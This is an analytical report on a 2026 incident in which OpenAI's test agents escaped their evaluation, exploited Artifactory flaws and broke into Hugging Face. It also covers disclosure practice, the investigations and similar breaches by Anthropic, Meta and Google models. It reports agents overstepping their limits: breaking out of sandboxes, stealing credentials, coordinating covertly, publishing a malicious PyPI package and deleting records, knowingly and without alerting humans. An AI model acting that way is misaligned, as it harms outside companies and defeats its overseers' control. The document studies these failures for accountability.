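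SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329* reports that the security company watchTowr had seen attackers exploiting the flaw by 1 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of the flaw the same day, and CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 2 September, five days after publication.

These attacks apparently began after JFrog published the flaw, so the five days are not directly comparable to the 49 days for CVE-2026-66384. A fairer comparison is the time between public evidence of exploitation and the KEV listing, which was about one day in each case.

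The attacks differed in who could see them. Outside firms watch the internet for attempts to break into exposed servers, and anyone can report what they find. The agents used CVE-2026-66384 on a private server at OpenAI, where no outside firm could have noticed it. When only a flaw's finder and vendor know about its use, the KEV catalogue depends on one of them reporting it.

### Was JFrog told immediately?

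JFrog wrote on 27 July that OpenAI had disclosed the flaws "responsibly and immediately". On 5 August it added that OpenAI was running a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event". JFrog did not say which event it meant, and both statements are hard to reconcile with the dates in OpenAI's report.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for months. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file there without permission on 20 April. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker trick a server into contacting addresses on the attacker's behalf. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents exploited a different flaw, in how access tokens were checked, to become administrators.

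OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory had stopped working, responders found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog the next day. In its report, OpenAI does not mention any earlier warning to JFrog about the flaw used in May.

JFrog's word "immediately" is therefore fair if measured from when the responders understood the takeover, but not if measured from the first exploitation. JFrog received the report of the token flaw 10 days after agents first used it, and 41 days after an Artifactory flaw was first used to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in August that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

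The claim about patching is harder to reconcile with the record. OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory server on 6 July and blocked the vulnerable functions, but agents reached the internet through it again on 8 July. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI first blocked Artifactory in the research environment and then removed it. The public fix came on 27 July, without the repair for CVE-2026-66384. JFrog may have given OpenAI a private version earlier, which would make the claim true for OpenAI, but other customers had to wait.

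The difference matters because JFrog used the case to argue that speed of repair is now the most important part of security. To judge that speed, customers need to know when JFrog learned of each flaw, finished each fix and released it. JFrog published only the release dates. If CVE-2026-65616 is the token flaw, 21 days passed between OpenAI's private report and the public record. That is longer than JFrog's account suggests, though not unusually long for a complicated product.

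### Which flaws led to Hugging Face?

OpenAI's report describes the exploited flaws in enough detail to compare them with JFrog's records, but leaves most of the matching to the reader.

| When agents used the flaw | Kind of flaw | Most similar CVE records | Match confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Faulty check of access tokens | CVE-2026-65616 | No |
| 8–13 July | Request forgery, which gave access to the internet | CVE-2026-65923, CVE-2026-65924, CVE-2026-65925 | No |
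| From 9 July | Path traversal in the image cache | CVE-2026-66384 | Yes, by OpenAI |
| 13 July | Unsafe deserialisation, which let agents run code on Artifactory | CVE-2026-65617 | No |

Deserialisation turns stored data back into objects a program can use, which is dangerous when the data comes from an attacker. CVE-2026-65617 is the only flaw of this kind in the July records, and Tran of OpenAI reported it, so the match is probably right. The token flaw is almost as easy to recognise.

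The most important flaw, the request forgery that gave the agents the internet access they needed to reach Hugging Face, is also the hardest to identify. JFrog published three request forgery flaws for the 7.161 series on 27 July, each in the handling of a different package type. A fourth, CVE-2026-65618, affected only older versions. OpenAI may also have meant a flaw that JFrog numbered later. CVE-2026-65923 is the best candidate because it is credited to Tran, but this is still a guess.

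Customers who could not upgrade at once needed to know which CVE records matched the exploited flaws so that they could decide which functions to switch off. Anyone who suspected an earlier break-in also needed to know, because each of the three records concerns a different type of package and an investigator would check different log entries for each. Customers who installed every update did not need this information unless they suspected an earlier break-in.

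### "Not an HDF5 vulnerability"

At Hugging Face, the agents used weaknesses in the workers that process uploaded datasets. OpenAI describes three. One let a dataset file expose other files on the worker, including credentials. Another was a memory over-read, in which a program returns data from a neighbouring part of its memory. The third was template injection, in which a program treats an attacker's text as instructions. This let the agents run commands.

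The first two involved HDF5, a file format for large scientific datasets. The non-profit HDF Group maintains the format and the library that reads it. The group wrote in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* that the exposure of files "was not an HDF5 vulnerability". An HDF5 file may refer to data stored outside it, and the library has followed such references since version 1.0.0. The library can open only what the program using it may open. The HDF Group called the incident a confused deputy problem, meaning that an outsider had induced a trusted program to misuse its authority.

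The argument is strong for HDF5's original purpose. A researcher may want a colleague's file to refer to measurements stored elsewhere on the same computer. If the library refused to follow such references, it could break files that people have used for decades. The CVE rules on documented options also partly support the HDF Group.

The rules help the HDF Group less if the feature is on by default. The HDF Group recommends that services reject external storage unless they need it, which suggests that the library otherwise allows it. Under the August 2026 guidance on dangerous defaults, the outcome would then depend partly on how widely known the behaviour is. The HDF Group can cite its documentation, but engineers at a company whose business is opening strangers' datasets apparently did not anticipate the behaviour, which is some evidence that it was not widely known.

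Hugging Face's dataset server had a vulnerability even if HDF5 has none. An uploaded file made the server disclose its own credentials, which meets the CVE definition of a vulnerability. The HDF Group's explanation supports this conclusion, since it located the problem "at the service's trust boundary". Its objection therefore justifies naming a different product in the CVE record, but not omitting the record.

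The HDF Group's statement also covers only the feature that reads external files and does not mention the memory over-read. The defence that the behaviour was intended would not apply to the over-read, because returning neighbouring memory is not documented behaviour. OpenAI did not say whether the faulty code was in the HDF5 library, in other software that used it or in Hugging Face's own programs, so it is unclear whether everyone who reads HDF5 files has the same problem.

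The template injection raises the same question. According to OpenAI, it involved fsspec, an open-source library that gives programs a common way to read files from different storage systems. The CVE number should go to either the library or each product that uses it, depending on whether developers can use the affected function safely.

Neither OpenAI's report nor the HDF Group's statement gives a CVE number for any of these three weaknesses, and no other public identifier is known. Hugging Face could claim the exemption for internal tools, but that exemption is a poor fit for workers whose results appear on public pages. Hugging Face has repaired its own servers, so only people who run similar systems still need an identifier.

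### What other operators lose without a number

Universities, companies and research institutes run their own services that open uploaded data. They may have copied the design of Hugging Face's dataset server or independently combined the same libraries. Because these weaknesses have no CVE record, security scanners don't flag them. An administrator who hasn't read about the incident may think a clean scan means the service is safe.

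A CVE number would also give operators a single entry for collecting what they learn, such as which version of a library is affected or which setting prevents the attack. Without one, this information is spread among forum posts, news stories and a 38-page technical report.

The HDF Group partly filled this gap. It advised services to limit which files their readers can open and from which locations, and to apply similar controls to other features that let a file refer to outside data. It also opened a public discussion, GitHub issue #6618, on how the library could help programs detect and block such references, and asked operators whether they accept files from strangers. People can discuss the problem together under that issue number, but scanners do not search for it and no agency sets a deadline for fixing the problem.

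OpenAI's agents had used their administrator rights to install plugins, small programs that extend JFrog's Artifactory. On 5 September JFrog disabled remote plugin installation by default, according to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. The notes described the change as security hardening and did not connect it with the incident. The change protects customers who upgrade, even if nobody decides whether the old default was a vulnerability.

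To protect themselves, operators of data pipelines would have needed both a CVE number and a description that matched their own systems, since many have built these from several components. A record that named only "the Hugging Face dataset server" would be easy for them to ignore. The most useful record would also list the libraries involved and state which uses of them are unsafe.

### How quickly attackers use what vendors publish

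Companies have reason to worry that publication helps attackers. For *Before We Knew It*, published in 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security firm Symantec, searched records of programs downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws. They then checked whether the files had appeared before the flaws became public. They found 18 zero-days, flaws that were attacked before disclosure, and those attacks had lasted 312 days on average before the flaws were disclosed. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

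These figures support both sides of the argument about early publication, because attacks went on for months before publication but became far more frequent after it. But the study could not separate the effect of a detailed description from that of a patch or a short notice, so it does not show how much a vendor gains by keeping its description vague.

A later experiment came closer to that question. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues gave AI agents 15 publicly known flaws to exploit. An agent using GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, exploited 87% of them with the CVE description and 7% without it. The sample was small, but the difference was large enough to show that the descriptions helped.

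By 2025, AI could turn CVE records into working attacks on a larger scale. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Saad Ullah and colleagues used AI agents to gather information about each flaw, rebuild the vulnerable software and produce an attack that a program could check. They succeeded with about half of 841 CVEs, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Most of a vendor's customers need more time and money to plan and test an upgrade than such a system needs to produce an attack.

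The July incident showed that the strongest models had advanced much further. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents noticed that the Linux version on their machine had a recently published flaw. They found an existing attack for it, adapted it and took control of the machine. They had found the Artifactory zero-days without any public description, and OpenAI wrote that advanced models can discover new ways to attack real systems without access to the source code. JFrog estimated that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours. Few criminals could pay for that much computing, but a published description would save them much of the work.

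### What a vendor gains by withholding details

JFrog's short records probably made copying harder in July, but they could not prevent it. Once a vendor releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find what changed. CVE-2026-82329 had a one-sentence description, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days. SecurityWeek also reported exploitation within days of disclosure. A vague record therefore protects customers for a few days at best, and AI is likely to shorten that time.

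This protection leaves customers with less information. Goodin noted that vendors commonly explain the conditions in which a flaw can be exploited, because customers need them to assess their risk. An administrator may learn from those conditions that the company does not use the affected function and can safely wait for the next planned upgrade. Without them, the administrator has to treat 13 flaws as equally urgent or rely on severity scores that do not reflect whether anyone has exploited the flaws.

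The size of JFrog's releases made this harder. JFrog listed 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August, compared with 20 between December 2021 and January 2026. AI models are finding flaws faster, which benefits customers who can keep up. As the list grows, customers who can't keep up have a greater need to know which three or four flaws someone has already exploited.

Disclosing which flaws agents had exploited would have given attackers some help by showing them which were worth their time. But it would not have shown them how to exploit those flaws, and a well-equipped attacker could try all 13 flaws anyway. Defenders would have gained much more, since they can normally upgrade or investigate only a few systems at once. JFrog had a sound reason to keep the steps of the attack private on 27 July, but that reason did not apply to disclosing which flaws the agents had exploited.

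OpenAI described the attacks on Artifactory in some detail on 26 August, 30 days after the July fix and two weeks after the record for CVE-2026-66384. The interval was reasonable for customers who had followed the advisories, but less so for operators of data pipelines, because the report also described the weaknesses in Hugging Face's workers, which no advisory had covered.

Since then JFrog has published less. By mid-September it had begun requiring a login for new self-hosted versions of Artifactory and their detailed release notes. This makes it harder for outsiders to compare versions, though an attacker with a stolen or legitimate customer account still can. On 26 October JFrog released version 7.161.36, which fixed several high-severity flaws. It withheld their CVE numbers until it had completed a "disclosure review", saying this was to protect customers who had not yet upgraded.

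JFrog's *Distribution Release Notes* contain the same statement about another of its products. Customers who read it learn that upgrading is important, but scanners cannot detect the problem until the CVE numbers appear. A week later, JFrog listed four CVE numbers for already public flaws in other suppliers' components. The release notes gave no end date for the review of flaws in JFrog's own code.

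## The full technical reports and the outside investigation

Three long accounts of the July intrusion followed Hugging Face's short notice of 16 July 2026. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also published on 26 August, describes findings from records that OpenAI showed the three investigators. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

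Each account rests on different evidence and leaves different things out.

| | Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI's report | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' position | Victim | Developer and operator of the attacking models | Outside researchers whom OpenAI invited |
| Main evidence | The agents' logs from a code sandbox, compared with Hugging Face's own | Internal logs, test records and files the agents had stored elsewhere | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI |
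| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 29 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Left out | How the agents escaped from OpenAI's test, which Hugging Face could not see | The names of Organization 1 and other outside services | Details of the research model and many quotations from the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI removed |
| Main new information | A count of the attacker's actions | The agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May | The number of agents and their motives |

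### Counting actions, machines and agents

Hugging Face worked mainly from logs the agents had left in a code sandbox, apparently the Modal application from which they attacked. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Fortune reported that most of the actions failed, so the total reflects how active the agents were more than how much damage they did.

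OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring the damage. It reports that agents ran commands on 41 production workers, and its table of events lists what the agents took and when, to the minute. They needed less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative access on several clusters. They collected database credentials, tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, a cloud account key and dozens of keys to other companies' services. These details fill much of the gap Secure Blink had found in the first notice. OpenAI did not name the other companies, although each would want to check whether anyone had misused its key.

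OpenAI also revealed that its agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run found six exposed user tokens. They used stolen access of this kind to create a repository and put two small web applications on Spaces. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The agents found the tokens more than six weeks before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline, and nothing in the July advice would have led the tokens' owners to look that far back. OpenAI did not say in its report whether it had contacted them.

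Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that exchanged messages through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on OpenAI's internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. A month earlier, Hugging Face had written of "an autonomous AI agent", in a passage that Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes. Hundreds of agents that shared tools and stolen credentials may have looked much like a single agent to Hugging Face.

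### Where the accounts agree and disagree

The accounts are less independent than Breached.company, a security news site, claimed. It counted four, including JFrog's disclosure, and described them as independent accounts that "corroborate each other on the forensics". But Wijk and colleagues received all their data from OpenAI, and they relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the break-in. If their account agrees with OpenAI's, both could contain the same mistake.

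Agreement between Hugging Face's account and OpenAI's material is better evidence, because the two companies kept separate records. Hugging Face counted the most actions on 11 July, the same day that traffic on the agents' message board peaked. Both sides also found that the activity against Hugging Face ended on 13 July.

Some of the reported times differ. Dubach says the agents ran their first command in the sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI's table lists 08:30 as the first time they ran code on Modal. The two may have counted different events. The difference hardly affects people who download models, but a Modal customer searching that morning's logs should start at 04:01.

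The accounts also differ on the agents' aims. Hugging Face and OpenAI both thought the agents were after the solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that most had a different main aim. In ExploitGym, an agent proves its success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from the system it was told to attack. The agents had worked out within hours what the flags should be, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Many therefore hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scoring worked.

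In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scoring, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the agents into these groups, and the researchers did not have time to review its work closely. The agents broke into another company's systems because they expected a check that OpenAI had not included.

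Some of OpenAI's statements have no outside support. For example, OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but did not say in its report which ones they checked.

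### What changed after the first notice

Anyone who read only the 16 July notice would have missed or misunderstood several things that the later accounts clarified. The table's last column shows which of these mattered to someone who had downloaded a public model that week.

| Subject | First notice, 16 July | Later accounts | Important to someone who downloaded a public model? |
|---|---|---|---|
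| Entry points | Two weaknesses that each let the intruder run code | One exposed files and one ran code (Hugging Face); another leaked memory (OpenAI) | No, unless they also ran a similar service |
| Dates | "Earlier this week" and "over a weekend" | 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face | Yes |
| Number of agents | A "swarm" of sandboxes, without a number | About 700 in the attack (Wijk and colleagues) | No |
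| Customer data | Still under assessment | Five customer datasets (Hugging Face); private files of 16 MB and 731 MB, and rows from private datasets (OpenAI) | No, but very important to owners of private data |
| Third parties | "Public services", none named | Modal, Organization 1 and others | Only if they also used an affected outside account |
| Private source repository | Not mentioned | Agents changed it on 13 July, but nobody merged or released the change (OpenAI) | Yes, if they also used Hugging Face's software |

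Once exact dates were published, people could compare their download times with the period of the attack, and OpenAI's table allows a more precise comparison. The first leak from a Hugging Face worker came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, so a model downloaded before then had left the Hub before the agents got into the company's systems. However, by 09:41 on Friday 10 July the agents already had the 14 user tokens with permission to change content. For models from those 14 accounts, a cautious user would start the period on Friday, but neither company has published the account names. None of the later reports records a change to a public model.

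The change to the source repository mattered because developers install software that Hugging Face builds from its source code. An intruder who can edit that code and start the automatic build may be able to slip something into a later release. Forty-one days after the first notice, OpenAI described how the attempt ended. Hugging Face had given readers some warning earlier, since noze's summary of the timeline lists source control among the agents' targets on 12 July. Dubach cautioned that a finding that no unauthorised package had shipped does not rule out write access by the intruder.

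The timeline's new description of the two entry points, which the security software company Elastic says "clarifies" them, is closer to a correction, because one of them did not run code at all. The change mattered to other operators because anyone who had used the notice to check a similar service would have looked for uploads that run commands and could have missed uploads that only read files.

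The description of what happened to customer data changed twice, first with Hugging Face's timeline and again a month later, when OpenAI described how agents had downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Earlier assurances continued to circulate. For example, SANS's *SEC536*, a security course page, attributes the statement that "no user data was taken" to Hugging Face.

### Whether Hugging Face corrected its notice

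Hugging Face published the new information in a separate document and apparently left its first notice unchanged. On 25 November 2026, more than four months after OpenAI had come forward, the notice had no visible correction. It described the attacker's model as "still not known" and the assessment of customer data as unfinished. Anyone who reached it through a search engine or an old news story would have found an outdated account.

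According to Dubach, the company corrected its timeline by changing the wording on how long the attack lasted. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* had given the duration as four and a half days, which covers the whole campaign, not just the time inside Hugging Face's systems.

Dubach thought that the first notice had expressed the right degree of certainty and that the account changed because the evidence changed. This is fair for most of the changes, which filled gaps that Hugging Face had openly left, but less convincing for the entry points, which the company had stated as fact. A dated line at the top of the notice, with a link to the timeline, would have been enough to correct it in either case. OpenAI had added such a correction to its Mixpanel notice in December 2025.

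Hugging Face may have seen the timeline mainly as a lesson for security specialists. According to Constellation Research, the company said it was releasing the details "because the technique matters more than the incident". People who only download models care more about the incident. One reader asked under the first notice whether there was a feed for future security incident notices, and the page shows no reply.

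### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI first invited the researchers to its offices for two days, starting on the evening of 29 July. They were not satisfied that they had seen enough, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

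The extra visits gave the researchers much more complete evidence. They started the first visit with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and later received about 200 more. When they warned that these might cover only a minority of the attack, OpenAI repeated their check and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a particular agent. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

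OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the attack on Hugging Face ended then. That period excluded the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May and their breach of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The researchers could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the security breach had spread or how well OpenAI had responded.

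The researchers had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. It cut details of how the research model had been trained and some figures. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The researchers paraphrased some of the other quotations and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

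### How independent was it?

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Some readers argued online that a study is not independent if the company it examines can cut the text, and that OpenAI could decline to invite the same researchers next time.

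Wijk and colleagues acknowledged some of this pressure. Apart from the cuts, they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their text in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and they wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during editing. They still stood by their substantive claims.

The researchers also listed weaknesses in their evidence. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. Some of the logs were incomplete or unreliable. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a long time. These agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the researchers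 could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI let the researchers see unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and twice gave them more data when they asked, which counts in favour of the arrangement. The researchers' unflattering findings included that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, and that none tried to alert a human.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It does not cover whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner, for instance after the alert of 27 June, because OpenAI's agreement with the researchers excluded that question. An outside judgement would have been valuable to companies that have to rely on OpenAI's controls.

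### Organization 1 and Modal

In its August report, OpenAI named Modal but, without explaining why, did not name Organization 1, the storage service where agents had misused a customer's account from 9 to 13 July.

Organization 1 benefits most from not being named. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service's own data or systems beyond the use of that account, but if the service were named, many readers would remember only its appearance in a report about a break-in. The account's owner also avoids attention. OpenAI benefits too, because the service's other customers do not know they have a reason to ask OpenAI questions.

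People who downloaded files from the affected account are worse off. The account had a public repository, similar to a model repository on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, one agent added a new tag to an existing repository. A tag is a readable name that points to a particular packaged program. OpenAI did not say which program the new tag pointed to or whether anyone outside the company had downloaded it. Someone who downloaded a program from this account in mid-July cannot check it without knowing which service and account were affected. The owner could warn regular users, but probably has no list of everyone who downloaded the files.

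Other storage companies are also harmed a little, because readers may suspect any of them. Security teams cannot search their logs for connections to a service if they do not know its name.

Modal's case shows that a company can be named in connection with a breach without being blamed for it. Hugging Face had contacted Modal by 13 July to shut the agents out of a customer's sandbox, so Hugging Face knew of the connection before publishing its first notice, which did not mention Modal. Tech Policy Press later cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agent had "compromised" a Modal customer. In August, OpenAI clarified that the weak point was the customer's open application, not Modal's platform.

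Once Modal's name was public, its other customers could check whether they had left anything open in the same way. Modal received some bad publicity, but it could also respond. Naming it on 16 July would have been harder to justify, because Hugging Face might not yet have known whether Modal or its customer was at fault.

Hugging Face took similar care with ExploitGym's maintainers. In its timeline, it named the test but added, in a passage Schneier quotes, that the maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI could have treated Organization 1 the same way after removing the dangerous files.

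The number of affected companies is also uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that, according to OpenAI, agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report describes intrusions into accounts or applications at Modal and Organization 1. Even if both are among the four, readers cannot identify the other two.

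### The case for investigators with legal powers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. It decides what to examine and can demand documents and testimony, and the company involved does not choose the investigators. Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal body with similar powers for serious AI incidents. It could also bring in outside experts such as METR. They accepted that the Hugging Face breach was less severe than a plane crash, but they expected worse incidents to follow.

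In a letter of 30 July, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups had already asked the Trump administration to investigate the breach with independent auditors, MeriTalk reported. The coalition wanted the inquiry to cover whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, a subject OpenAI had excluded from the private investigation.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew of such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered or confirmed them. This is not quite true of the July intrusion, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own role, and Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI might have struggled to keep its part secret for long. The argument is stronger for break-ins at companies that keep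 few logs, and for what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network, where no outside victim could report it.

According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what had caused the behaviour. In August the researchers received transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI staff members, but they could not run the main model or examine its training.

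One practical problem for a public investigator would be that the risk of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to hand over damaging records. In *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, December 2025), the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that AI incident reporting could lead to litigation and that disclosure rules sometimes produce little useful information. He preferred a narrower system for critical incidents. Jeanmarie, of the non-profit Future Society, replied that a well-designed system would lower the legal risk, because a company in court has to show that it acted reasonably.

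In aviation, US law partly addresses this problem by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue on other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would make companies more willing to cooperate. It would also deny injured parties the best account of what happened when they go to court, which may be hard to defend when the victim is a small company without its own forensic staff.

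Preserving and analyzing the evidence is another difficulty. Aircraft wreckage can stay in a hangar for months, but a company that has been hacked has to rebuild its machines quickly, as Hugging Face did, and this can erase traces of the intruder. An investigator would need a rule requiring companies to copy the affected systems before rebuilding them. To read millions of lines of agent records, the investigator would also need enough computing power and AI models from a developer that was not under investigation.

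How much to keep secret would be harder to settle. OpenAI removed technical details to protect its research, and any developer would ask a public body to leave out such details too. But an official investigator could read them and decide for itself what to publish.

Such an investigation would also be slow. METR expected a full one to take weeks or months, and proposed that investigators first publish a narrower report with the basic facts. That early report would be the useful one for people who need to check a download, but only if a public investigator could publish such facts sooner than Hugging Face, whose dates came out 11 days after its first notice.

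## Disclosures by other AI developers whose models entered outside systems

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own test records for similar cases. By 18 September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills before release, had built all of these tests. The test environments were connected to the internet when they should not have been.

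When a developer's model entered an outside system, the developer had to warn the victim before anyone else could act. The developer had caused the intrusion and had a log of the model's actions, while the victim might not have known that anything had happened. When an intruder breaks into a repository, by contrast, the operator has to warn its users.

### Anthropic's search of past tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives most of the key dates. The company began its search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. It contacted Irregular and the three victims on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third.

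In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and was told there was no internet access. One fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that website, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application. The third case involved a malicious software package.

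Anthropic named two of the three models but none of the victims. It described the weaknesses only by type, such as weak passwords and a web page that exposed login details. Most were faults in how a company had set up its own site, so CVE numbers would have helped few others.

The case for withholding the victims' names is also stronger here than in most breaches. These companies had not agreed to take part in a test, and naming them would have drawn criminals to sites with poor security. But people whose details were in the database then had to rely on the victim to warn them. Without identifying anyone, Anthropic could have published the times and network addresses of the 9,000 scans so that operators of the scanned systems could check their logs. This might also have helped the third victim recognise itself.

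Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was to investigate the cases independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. It said it had notified all affected parties but did not say when.

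The September report also changed the description of the Opus 4.7 case. According to a summary in the report, the model downloaded user data in bulk "and deleted records". The July post had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, but no deletion. The victim needed to know about the deletion so that it could restore the records from a backup, though Anthropic may have told the company privately in July.

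Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models tended to misread evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The July post has a dated note correcting the name of a test, but none about this much larger change.

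### A malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the case that worried Anthropic most. In the test material, the model found a fictional company's instructions telling its developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It published malicious code under the package's name on PyPI, the public repository that had also carried the tampered LiteLLM versions in March. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials to the model. The model used them to get into that company's live database.

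PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, less than half the time the LiteLLM versions had stayed up. Nobody at Anthropic knew about it at the time. After finding the case in July, the company told PyPI's staff and sent them indicators of compromise.

Anthropic's July post did not include those indicators or the package's name, and it cited no advisory. The CVE rules exclude new malware, but an entry in the OSV database would have let security scanners look for this package. Anthropic later released a transcript of the run, which is valuable to people who study how models behave. But an administrator checking a machine needs a name and a file hash, and should not have to search a record of nearly 1,900 actions to find them.

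It is less clear whether Anthropic warned everyone who had downloaded the package. The three organisations it contacted on 27 July included the security company, but not the owners of the other 14 machines. The September statement that it had notified "all affected parties" may cover them. Anthropic believed that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the danger was small. Unlike LiteLLM, the package had a new name and no existing users. Still, the owners would want to know, because the scanner that leaked its credentials shows that such machines can be vulnerable too.

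### Meta and Google spoke after press reports

Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August, after The Information's exclusive report, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. In a statement quoted by Willison, a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that a Muse Spark model had "exploited a security vulnerability" in another company. Meta did not name the company or identify the vulnerability. Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised a "full retrospective".

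Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the victim and whether it had informed any federal agency (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked whether Meta had a standard process for notifying and helping outside organisations that its models break into. Her questions covered almost everything that Meta's first statement had left out. Meta had until 7 September to reply.

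Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Google learned of this at the end of July and confirmed the cases on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

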